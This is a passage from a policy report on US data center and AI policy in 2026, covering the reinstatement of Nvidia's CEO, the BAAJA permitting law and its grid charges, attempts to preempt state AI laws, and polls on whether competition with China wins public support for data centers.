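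A source familiar with the discussions told Curi and colleagues that "Jensen is too big to fail." Allies had made this case to Trump in terms of the whole economy. *Trump’s push to reinstate Jensen Huang signals Nvidia’s CEO is too big* (Reklaitis 2026) compares the episode with the rescue of banks in 2008 and 2009. The comparison is limited, because the government then put public money into companies that were about to collapse, while Nvidia was highly profitable, needed no money and got none.

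The episode still matters for premise 4, because it gives investors a reason to believe in an implicit guarantee. They saw AI shares fall and the president then intervene in a private company's choice of leader, partly to stop the fall. A lender could reasonably infer that he would do more if a large developer were about to default. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7% that Monday. Some of the rise surely reflected Huang's skill. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair thought he would have been difficult to replace. Some of it may have reflected relief that Washington was paying attention, and nobody can separate the two.

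By December 1, Trump was saying that he had averted a "market collapse", according to Casiano and Sorace (2026) in *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*. This is hard to believe in full, because shares had started to fall before Huang resigned and fell again after he returned. The Nasdaq stood at 24,187 on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), slightly below its close on November 5. Prices might have dropped further without Huang, but his reinstatement did not remove the worries about debt and investment returns that had started the slump.

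Members of both parties criticized the intervention. Warren called the decision to bring Huang back "reckless" and said the company still owed Congress answers about export controls. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked what the finding of no security risk was based on. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump himself held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia investments at the end of 2025. The White House replied that outside institutions manage his portfolio with computer models that copy market indexes, and that neither he nor his family can influence it.

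### From China to recession

Trump wanted Huang back partly because he feared that a Chinese company might hire him, and with him "the vast amount of knowledge in his brain". This was not a strong reason, because U.S. export controls already restrict what Americans may do to help China make advanced chips, and Huang had given no public sign of wanting to move. China was also the best reason for keeping him out, since his relationship with a suspected agent had coincided with Nvidia's lobbying to sell more chips there. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had circulated a memo about it to senior officials earlier in the year. Trump's allies replied that the intelligence never showed that Huang was compromised, and a source close to Vance said that keeping him was the best option for national security.

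The fall in the share price seems to have persuaded the board. Trump told CNBC that persuading the directors was "a lot easier" on Sunday than a week and a half earlier, and suggested that the fall had helped. He also said in the interview, transcribed in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), that the country had to "protect our geniuses".

The White House had raised fears about the economy in its case a year earlier. On November 24, 2025, less than three weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth. A reversal would risk recession, he wrote, and "We can't afford to go backwards." He was not offering anyone money, but his economic reason for supporting the buildout did not depend on competition with China.

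This reason has some force. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will use about 3.6% of the country's economic output each year. If companies halved their spending, demand would fall by about 1.8% of output, enough to turn slow growth into a recession. The loss to American producers would be smaller, because much of the money goes to chips made in Taiwan. Falling share prices would also make households spend less. The richest tenth of families own about 85% of stock wealth, so they would lose most of the money. Electricians and plumbers on data center sites could lose their jobs.

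But the fear of recession supports a different policy from the one companies have asked for. To protect jobs, the government can lower taxes for everyone, extend unemployment benefits or repair bridges, and the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates. None of these requires the public to guarantee loans for data centers that customers no longer want. Such guarantees could prolong construction the country doesn't need, just as government support kept the trucking company Yellow operating for three more years.

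The two reasons also create different incentives. The China argument justifies helping a data center if it makes the country safer, which officials can at least try to check. The recession argument justifies helping the industry because it is large and deeply in debt, so each company that borrows and builds more strengthens the case for its own rescue. Warren's worry about OpenAI's web of deals is similar. Sacks answered in November 2025 that other developers would replace one that failed. That is probably right for a single failure, but he did not say what the government should do if all five ran short of money together.

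## Faster permits and fewer rules in the name of competition with China

Faster permits cost the Treasury almost nothing, so politicians can grant them more easily than loans or tax credits. They also address the better-supported half of premise 4, since American developers wait years for power lines. Some technology companies also want freedom from state and local rules, including laws about what AI products may do. OpenAI asked for both in its March 2025 submission to the White House. Congress has since passed a major permitting law, but in 2025 it twice declined to override state AI laws.

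### From an executive order to a law

President Trump's order of July 23, 2025 applied mainly to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. He told agencies to look for ways to exempt them from environmental review, and to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. A developer could therefore take a federal loan without the years of study it might otherwise require. But an executive order only directs federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it, as Trump had just revoked Biden's.

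On December 18, 2025, the House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196. The bill would have required environmental reviews for fewer federal decisions and given opponents only 150 days to sue. Supporters said it would help the country "lead the world in the AI race", the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Full environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average, and a quarter took more than six, according to White House figures cited by the news site TechInformed.

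A narrower bill, the Protect American AI Act, followed in March 2026 but stalled. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, sponsored it to limit federal lawsuits against data center permits, as Davidson (2026) reported in *House Judiciary sets vote on data center lawsuit bill*. Under the House Judiciary Committee's text, appeals courts would have fast-tracked challenges, and developers could have moved existing cases to those courts. Opponents would have had 90 days to sue, according to *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that fought the bill. They might have spent much of that time finding out who was building, because developers often work through shell companies and secrecy agreements.

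The bill that succeeded was mostly about energy. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, with 15 Democrats in favor (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House passed it 249–176 on December 1, and Trump signed it on December 3 (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*).

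Trump presented the permitting law as a way to compete with China, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026). At the signing, he said China had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years while the United States had built one, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). But the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) opens with faster permits, lower costs and jobs. Wind and solar developers, oil and gas companies and labor unions all supported the bill for their own reasons. A bill written for AI alone had failed eight months earlier, so this coalition's support probably helped the law pass more than the China argument did.

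### What the new law changes in reviews and lawsuits

BAAJA sets deadlines for reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act and narrows what agencies must study. It cuts the time to sue from five years to 150 days, Inquisitr reports, and lets only people who took part in the formal comment period sue. A resident who learns of a project after that period closes could no longer do so. The bill also gives courts less power to halt construction. Democratic leaders in the House charged that it "eliminates judicial review", which is an overstatement.

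Some of the changes help clean energy. The law protects permits that agencies have already issued, which matters to wind developers because the Trump administration has tried to stop their projects. It also gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines that states might otherwise delay.

For data centers, these power lines are the main benefit. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls BAAJA "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure. King, Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, modeled the bill as first introduced. They projected that companies would build lines between regions almost three times as fast as in the past decade or so, and that the country would have an extra 17 to 249 GW of clean power by 2040.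 That range is too wide to give much idea of how much power data centers will gain.

The extra power will also arrive late if the next two years settle the race. Jason Grumet, who heads a clean power trade group, expects permits for a major project to take two to three years instead of six to eight. A developer who applies in January 2027 would then have permits in 2029 or 2030, and would still have to build the line. BAAJA could do a lot for American electricity in the 2030s, but it can do little to provide the 50 GW that Anthropic wanted for AI by 2028.

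The new federal permitting law also can do little when a county rejects a data center. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) explain in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* that developers put the vast majority of data centers on private land, where they need state and local approval. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 106 projects in the first half of 2026, and nothing in the law stops them from continuing. A 150-day limit on federal environmental lawsuits would not have saved the Digital Gateway in Virginia, which failed over its local rezonings.

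A court ruling that narrowed the reach of the Clean Water Act had already let dozens of data centers skip federal water permits, according to *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026). The day before Trump signed BAAJA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a rule that further limits states' power to hold up energy projects over water quality (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

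### What data centers will have to pay

In BAAJA, Congress coupled faster permits with an order that federal regulators make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. A new power line for one large data center can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and households pay part of that if the utility spreads the cost over all its customers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright summed up the rule for developers as "you've got to bring capital upfront", in ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026).

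The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, estimates that data centers will contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, a figure from the consultancy Grid Strategies. In *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) calculate that data centers would pay $20 billion of this anyway, so the bill adds $35 billion. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported their work. Their estimate dates from November 2, before the Senate vote, and the actual amount will depend on rules that regulators have not yet written. Geman expects companies to lobby hard over those rules.

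An extra $35 billion over ten years is $3.5 billion a year. Even if Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid all of it, the charge would be less than half a percent of what they plan to spend this year.

The industry could easily gain more from speed than the $35 billion it would pay under the law. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay costs American developers about $5.4 billion per gigawatt, so the industry would recover the $35 billion if the law brought about 6.5 GW of data centers into service one year sooner. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, another sponsor, called the law "a strong, bipartisan whack against an industry run amok." That description may hold for households that no longer pay for a data center's power line, but the industry can pay the charge and still come out ahead.

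King and colleagues project that the bill would also modestly lower the average household's annual electricity costs, by $50 to $78 in 2040, partly through cheaper power and partly because other customers would no longer pay for data centers. According to Goggin and colleagues, the bill requires the new transmission charges of utilities but lets states choose whether to adopt further safeguards, called a "Ratepayer Protection Floor."

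Another bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would have states consider making data centers pay the full cost of the electricity upgrades they need. A House committee approved it 52 to 0 in July, and the full House later passed it, according to the National Association of Counties' *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*. Members of both parties seem willing to support data centers as long as their voters don't have to pay for the upgrades.

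### The charge of a covert bailout

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that BAAJA is a covert bailout, Cheryl Block's term for a rescue through looser rules or tax relief, though they accept that it does not spend public money on AI companies. They say the law helps protect an investment bubble from market discipline, and that its supporters hurried to pass it before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

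Block's definition requires an intention to save companies in distress, and the timing of this law is evidence against that. The sponsors had negotiated for months before they introduced the bill on September 30, and AI shares were still setting records in October. Some Democrats wanted to wait for their new majority, but this shows only that they expected a better deal next year. The law also helps solar farms and gas pipelines that would need permits even without AI, and it charges AI companies an extra $35 billion, which a rescue would be unlikely to do.

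Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer have a better case on who is harmed. As with the steel mills in 1981, people living near data centers could breathe dirtier air at no cost to the federal budget. Liu and colleagues cite a forecast that the gas plants planned for data center sites would raise emissions from American power generation about 10% above their 2025 level if developers built them all. The EPA exempted some of these plants from limits on pollutants that cause acid rain. Such an exemption is a hidden subsidy in the ordinary sense, even though the companies were not in trouble.

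Another of their examples fits the label a little better, because its timing looks more like a response to falling shares. On November 12, a week after the Nasdaq's 5.5% fall, the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. But the administration presented this as an update to old rules, and no large AI developer was on the verge of bankruptcy.

Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) sensibly concludes that BAAJA neither purely favors the data center industry nor punishes it. It also describes a leaked transcript in which opponents, within hours of the bill's release, planned to tie it to data centers, which most Americans dislike. Supporters also framed the bill to suit their audience. The climate group Evergreen Action denied in the title of *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that it was a "Pro Data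 Center Bill".

### Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. Republicans had put the ban in the bill, and 215 of them voted for the bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that the country could not beat China with fifty different sets of rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban.

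Trump tried again in November, writing that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". He asked Congress to put such a standard in the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he described a "race with adversaries for supremacy", told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. An order like this does not cancel any state law. The government has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress has to pass a new federal statute. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national law.

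Supporters cited competition with a rival in all of these attempts, more consistently than they did for BAAJA. They also have an argument that doesn't depend on China, which is that a company selling one product in fifty states can waste a lot of money on fifty versions of the same form. Avoiding that waste is one reason the federal government sets safety standards for cars. Those standards replace state rules, but the House's 2025 ban would have removed state laws without adding federal protections.

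AI companies disagree about the ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in June 2025 as too blunt for a technology that changes so quickly. He also believes the US is competing with China and wants strict export controls, so a person can accept premise 1 and still want states to regulate AI.

### Which rules slow construction

In his December 2025 order, Trump asked his advisers to propose a law overriding state AI rules, but told them to leave alone state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. The exception is odd because he cited a race that supposedly depends on compute, and these are the state laws that most directly affect how much of it Americans can build.

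Center for American Progress Action, the political arm of a liberal think tank, says that the House's 2025 ban would have taken away local governments' power to restrict data centers. This is debatable, because the ban was aimed at laws on AI models and systems, and a zoning rule about noise or water doesn't regulate a model. But the ban's exceptions included laws that streamline zoning, so a court might have read it more broadly. Either way, state and local rules differ greatly in how they affect construction.

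| Rule | Effect on building data centers | Federal action by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local zoning and moratoriums | Can stop a project at that site | Mostly unchanged |
| State rules on connecting large users to the grid | Can delay power for years | Federal regulators declined to take over |
| State approval of power lines between states | Can delay or block a line | BAAJA widens federal authority |
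| State water-quality reviews | Can delay pipelines and some other projects | BAAJA and an EPA rule narrow them |
| State laws on AI products | Little direct effect | Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025; Trump ordered legal challenges |

The grid connection row covers another failed attempt to shift authority from the states to Washington. In October 2025, Wright argued that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity, had authority over how large users connect to interstate power lines. He wanted faster connections for data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is short. According to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*, the commissioners unanimously declined in June 2026 to take the process over from the states. If the aim is to add domestic computing capacity soon, this decision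 probably mattered more than any state law on chatbots.

California's main law on advanced AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives developers no reason to build data centers abroad. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and these duties are the same whether they train a model in Ohio or Norway. The fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is small next to the $22 billion of hardware in a one-gigawatt data center.

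State AI laws could slow data center construction indirectly. If states banned profitable uses of AI, companies would earn less and might build fewer data centers. A company that faces unlimited lawsuits may also struggle to borrow. But such losses would have to be very large to noticeably affect budgets of this size, and supporters of preemption should be able to name a data center that a state AI law has stopped, just as they can name many that zoning boards have stopped.

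State product laws can also apply to Chinese companies that do business in the state. But they would be much harder to enforce against Moonshot in Beijing than against OpenAI, and anyone can download Moonshot's model and run it privately. It is therefore fair to complain that these laws burden American companies more, but that complaint doesn't depend on where data centers are built.

### The lobbying

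The groups that lobby for the buildout often ask for both kinds of relief together. One coalition told Congress that faster permits would let companies build "the data centers needed to lead in artificial intelligence". Johnson (2026), in *Permitting the AI Bubble*, a critical newsletter, calls the signatories industry front groups and finds that BAAJA met all three of their main demands: the SPEED Act's limits on reviews, narrower state water reviews and faster approval of transmission lines. But the signatories also wanted the customers who benefit from new lines to pay for them, so they and BAAJA's sponsors agreed on who should bear part of the cost as well.

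In October 2026, OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone came together in the American Infrastructure Alliance. OpenAI needs the computing capacity, and SoftBank helps finance it. Blackstone owns QTS, the developer that abandoned the Digital Gateway. All three would gain from more construction even if it changed nothing in China. That is a reason to ask them for evidence on premise 3, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

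State capitals may become the more important place to lobby because BAAJA leaves states so much power. A state legislature can usually limit what its counties may forbid. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and mostly conservative state legislators write model policies, had a draft statement on data centers in July 2026. A model policy has no legal force until a legislature adopts it, but legislators can copy one quickly.

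The largest reported sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants national AI rules instead of rules that vary by state, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, about a fifth of Leading the Future's initial commitments, to an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

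### Mutually assured deregulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the law professor Gilad Abiri, makes the most developed case against dropping AI rules to win a race. Under the policy Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", a government gives up safety rules because it expects a lead in AI to make it more secure. The policy makes sense only if it delivers a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security, and Abiri doubts that it would deliver any of them.

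Abiri first argues that leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that drops a safety rule to get ahead may lose its lead within months and still be without the rule. More recent evidence on Chinese models mostly supports this.

Abiri also argues that rules don't always slow companies down. Clear rules can make investing less risky because companies know what they are liable for, and Abiri credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. This is the weakest part of the argument. Although good rules can help an industry, badly written ones can waste years, and the average environmental impact statement took 4.5 years.

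Abiri also argues that AI without safeguards threatens security. In the near term, it gives hostile governments better tools for propaganda, and later it makes it easier for more people to build biological weapons. In the long run, developers might release systems that nobody can control. These dangers cross borders, so a careless release in either Shenzhen or San Francisco can harm Americans.

Suppose safety testing takes developers in the United States and China three months. If only the United States drops it, American developers gain three months. If China then drops it too, the gap returns to what it was, and neither country tests its models. This is the same trap as the security dilemma, except that the countries give up safety tests instead of building weapons.

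The best reply is that this argument supports a treaty rather than American rules alone. If China has already dropped its tests and the United States keeps its own, Americans still face the danger from untested Chinese models and also fall three months behind. Those months could matter enormously if AI begins to automate AI research and the leader pulls away. Abiri can't rule that out with data on how quickly followers caught up in the past.

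The argument about competition with China works well against rules that delay projects by months. It is much weaker against a law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan, which takes some staff time and delays nothing important. China also has more rules than the argument assumes. Its regulators require companies to register public chatbots and label AI-generated content, and they have been strict about political speech. Many of these rules protect the Communist Party more than the public, but they still restrict products, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones despite them.

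Abiri's objection doesn't apply to most of BAAJA either. A faster permit for a power line in New Mexico doesn't remove a safety test from any model, and a bad permit mainly harms the people and land nearby. China combines quick construction permits with close control of what its chatbots may say. An American government could also approve power lines in two years and still require developers to test their models.

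## What polls show about the China argument

Politicians and companies bring up China partly because they expect the argument to win voters over. Pollsters have tested whether it does many times since 2025, but they often fail to separate three questions: whether the United States should lead in AI, whether it should build more data centers to do so, and whether one should be built near the respondent's home. Support drops from each question to the next. Someone can want America to lead and oppose a nearby data center without contradiction, because one county's refusal has little effect on the country's computing capacity.

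### Leading the world in AI

Most Americans like the idea of the US leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 adults rated the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Of those adults, 72% gave a 6 or higher, and 37% gave a 10. Ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost the same. RAND, which paid for the survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts, concluded that the public gives "a resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win this race. That conclusion is too strong, because a 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale and respondents could choose a 10 without having to give anything up.

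Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used a verbal scale instead of a numerical one. Of 3,488 adults surveyed on June 22–28, 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34% said somewhat, and 22% said not too or not at all. This looks less enthusiastic than RAND's result, but the scales differ too much to show whether opinion changed. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leadership extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

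Pew Research Center also asked which country is ahead. China was chosen by 36% and the United States by 12%, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were unsure. The United States leads in both computing capacity and models, so the most popular answer is probably wrong. This result also suggests that warnings about China can change fewer minds than the people who make them may think, since many voters already believe that China is winning.

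Polls find that most Americans are concerned about China getting ahead in AI, but one that also asked about other dangers found more concern about those. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a technology industry group, surveyed 1,978 registered voters on November 22–24, 2025, and 69% said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults on June 18–19, 2026, and found 65% at least somewhat concerned about the country falling behind China. The survey also asked about five other dangers, and China ranked last. Only 25% were very concerned about falling behind China, compared with 47% for job losses and 51% for cyberattacks on places such as hospitals and power grids.

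The Associated Press and the research center NORC found a similar order of priorities in October 2026 (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, close to Pew's 43%.

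Politicians also use the race as a reason to drop AI rules, but a large majority of the public wants to keep them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% put speed first. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology and so would have had little reason to seek this result. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slow AI down.

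Neither question mentioned that safety might mean falling behind China, and few people will say they are against safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that when an April 2026 poll did mention this, a majority of voters still preferred stricter rules. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats or independents. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers. The coalition has a clear interest in the answer because the survey also covered copyright protection, which would help its members against AI companies.

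### Building more data centers to win the race

The Center Square's *Poll* put the trade-off to voters most directly. Noble Predictive Insights conducted it for the conservative-leaning news service on June 1–4, 2026, surveying 2,585 registered voters by text message and through an online panel that people volunteer to join. Fifty-four percent said more data centers are not worth the potential strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, 29% said building more is important for national security and competing with China, and 17% were unsure.

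Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 41% choosing competition with China and 44% choosing the strain. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 19% chose competition and 63% chose the strain.

Mike Noble, who founded the polling firm, said that "only 29% thought it was important for national security". This misreads the question, which made voters choose between national security and the strain data centers cause. A voter who thinks data centers help national security but aren't worth the strain probably chose the strain. The 29% are the people who put security first, so the share who think data centers matter for security at all must be higher. For a politician deciding whether to approve or subsidize data centers, though, the 29% figure is more useful than that larger share because it measures the trade-off.

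Noble also blamed the result on poor messaging by the people making the case. The Rainey Center, a policy group that advises on how to win support for data centers, included its own message in a poll. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) surveyed 1,010 registered voters from an online panel on May 15–18. Before one question, respondents read that if the country doesn't build enough data centers, technology companies "may build them in other countries, including China".

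That is premise 3, and the voters heard no reply to it. Even so, 48% wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first, "even if it means more data centers are built overseas", while only 28% wanted to make building at home easier. Republicans were evenly split, at 39% each. Voters who called themselves very conservative were the only ideological group that favored building at home, by 42% to 35%.

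The wording probably swayed respondents in both directions. The introduction mentioned China, but the answer said only "overseas", and a respondent who pictured Canada would have had less to fear. The phrase "local concerns" also sounds sympathetic.

The Rainey Center had asked the same question of 1,008 voters on February 25–27. Its earlier *Data Centers* memo (2026) reported that 32% wanted easier building at home and presented this as evidence that national security "shifts the debate". The memo left out that the other answer had led by ten points. The center also hadn't asked anyone the question without the introduction about China, so it couldn't tell whether mentioning China had changed voters' answers. By May the gap had grown to 20 points.

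ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports how people answered a question that mentioned neither China nor any costs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors the buildout, worked with the polling firm Public First, which asked 2,007 adults online on August 8–12 whether the country should build more of several things.

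| More of this in America? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers for banking, streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Data centers for government data | 37% | 26% |
| Offices for a new American AI laboratory | 34% | 29% |
| Data centers for training AI models | 31% | 33% |

People planning to vote Republican in the midterms supported data centers for AI training by 46% to 24%, while those planning to vote Democratic opposed them by 41% to 29%. Data centers for government data were more popular than those for AI training. This loosely fits the weak version of the domestic buildout argument, that some secure capacity at home is worth having, though storing tax records is a different job from training a classified model.

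Support for building more was 29% in the Center Square poll, 28% in the Rainey Center's and 31% in ITIF's. Opposition varied much more, from 33% when the question left out the drawbacks to 48% and 54% when it included electricity and water. Mentioning drawbacks therefore seems to increase opposition, and mentioning China does not seem to add much support. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three surveys had different dates and samples, and not all of their questions were about AI training.

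### One near home

Opposition usually rises again when polls ask about the respondent's own area. A Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, described in The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), found that 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) reports that a June survey by The Economist and YouGov put opposition at 60%.

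*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centers in respondents' areas rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in the summer. The survey is especially useful because the Annenberg Public Policy Center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, has no evident stake in the outcome and had asked the question before.

Two advocacy-minded sponsors found less opposition. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, reported in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) that 57% of respondents opposed a data center that came with no AI-specific rules. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, found that 34% opposed a data center near their home and 38% favored one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*.

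| Source | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Star (Quinnipiac) | March | Americans nationwide | Not given | 65% |
| Axios (Milltown Partners) | May 10–20 | 6,872 registered voters | 38% | 34% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters | 21% | 57% |
| Draeger (Economist/YouGov) | June | Americans nationwide | 24% | 60% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 14% | 61% |
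| ITIF (Public First) | August 8–12 | 2,007 adults | 26% | 46% |

Wording can explain some of the spread. Quinnipiac asked about an AI data center, while Annenberg asked about data centers in general, and ITIF's results suggest that mentioning AI training lowers support. Annenberg also let people say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and a quarter did.

Milltown's result is harder to explain. The difference is far too large to be chance, and the firm had surveyed extra voters in Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, all of which have projects under way. The firm's interest is a reason for caution, but its other findings are unfavorable to the industry. Its respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers by 49% to 16%. Voters also rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure in November 2026.

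The drop in support between national and local questions is clearest among Republicans. Most call US leadership in AI extremely or very important, and more support than oppose building data centers to train AI. Yet 54% oppose a new data center in their own area, according to Annenberg, compared with 69% of Democrats. Republicans may therefore welcome an appeal to national leadership but still oppose a data center in their own town.

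### What the opposition is about

Several researchers think people who oppose data centers are objecting mainly to AI, rather than to water use and noise, which a developer could address with better cooling and thicker walls. Seb Wride of Public First argues that developers are directly exposed to a larger dispute over how fast to move on AI. The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, which believes that American security will depend on data centers, reached a similar conclusion from an experiment. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. People seemed to judge the other three on their own merits, but to treat a data center as a chance to judge the AI industry.

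In Annenberg's polls, however, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed (42% in spring, 39% in summer). People who use AI often were much less pessimistic about it than people who never do, but the two groups opposed local data centers about equally. Dislike of AI may explain much of the earlier opposition, but it can't easily explain the sudden rise.

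Sagatelova and Becker (2026), in *What's in It for Me?*, blame distrust of big companies and government. They work for Third Way, a center-left think tank that wants more data centers, and they questioned an online group of 100 swing voters on June 2. As they acknowledge, a group like this can't measure public opinion, but it can show how people reason. Most supporters called data centers a "necessary evil". Participants watched Sam Altman testify to Congress about the benefits, and most did not believe him. One said, "he's selling his own medicine." Sagatelova and Becker give competition with China as a reason to build, but none of the participants they quote mentions China.

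Conditions attached to a project seem to matter more. In an earlier Third Way poll, people favored data centers in their state by 43% to 41% if the buildings used no water and did not raise other customers' bills. In the AI Policy Institute survey, opposition to a local data center fell from 57% to 38% once it came with AI safety guardrails. The institute had an interest in that result, and the appealing word "guardrails" may have influenced the answers. Still, both results suggest that many opponents would accept a data center on terms they considered fair.

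### Why the winning arguments may not win anyone over

In May, the Rainey Center read the voters in its poll eight arguments for data centers. After each, voters said whether it made them more or less likely to support construction. Each argument's score is the percentage who said more likely minus the percentage who said less likely.

| Argument | Net score |
|---|---|
| New data centers bring their own power and recycle water | +37 |
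| They pay taxes that lower their neighbors' property taxes | +36 |
| They create blue-collar jobs | +35 |
| AI keeps prices low and fights inflation | +33 |
| AI keeps the economy growing | +31 |
| Otherwise China will win the "AI arms race" | +30 |
| They make streaming and email storage cheap | +26 |
| Otherwise they will be in China, where its government could reach your photos and passwords | +24 |

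The arguments about taxes, jobs and inflation all scored higher than those about China. Each score could be off by about five points by chance, so inflation's three-point lead over the arms race may be due to chance. The property tax argument's lead over the one about photos and passwords is much less likely to be. The low score for the photos argument is surprising, because 66% of the same voters said it was extremely or very important to keep Americans' personal data out of data centers in China and other adversary countries. Perhaps they correctly doubted that failing to build a data center in Ohio would put their photos in China.

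The voters also ranked seven priorities for data center policy. Protecting local land and water came first. Beating China came last, with 10% ranking it first and 36% ranking it last. The ranking is better evidence than the scores because voters had to choose between priorities.

The scores do not measure persuasion. People are poor judges of what changes their minds, and many answer according to whether they like the argument or data centers. Suppose 30 of 100 voters support data centers, 50 oppose them and 20 are unsure. After hearing the China argument, all 30 supporters say it makes them more likely to support construction, 10 annoyed opponents say it makes them less likely, and the other 60 report no change. The argument scores +20 (30 minus 10) even though nobody has changed sides.

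The Rainey Center's own results suggest that something like this happened. It told voters that modern data centers recycle their water, and the net score for that fact rose from +20 in February to +31 in May. Over the same months, the lead of local concerns over building at home doubled to 20 points. If the questions are numbered in the order voters saw them, people in May put local concerns first even though they had just read about recycled water, community funds and grid upgrades and said that these facts made them more supportive.

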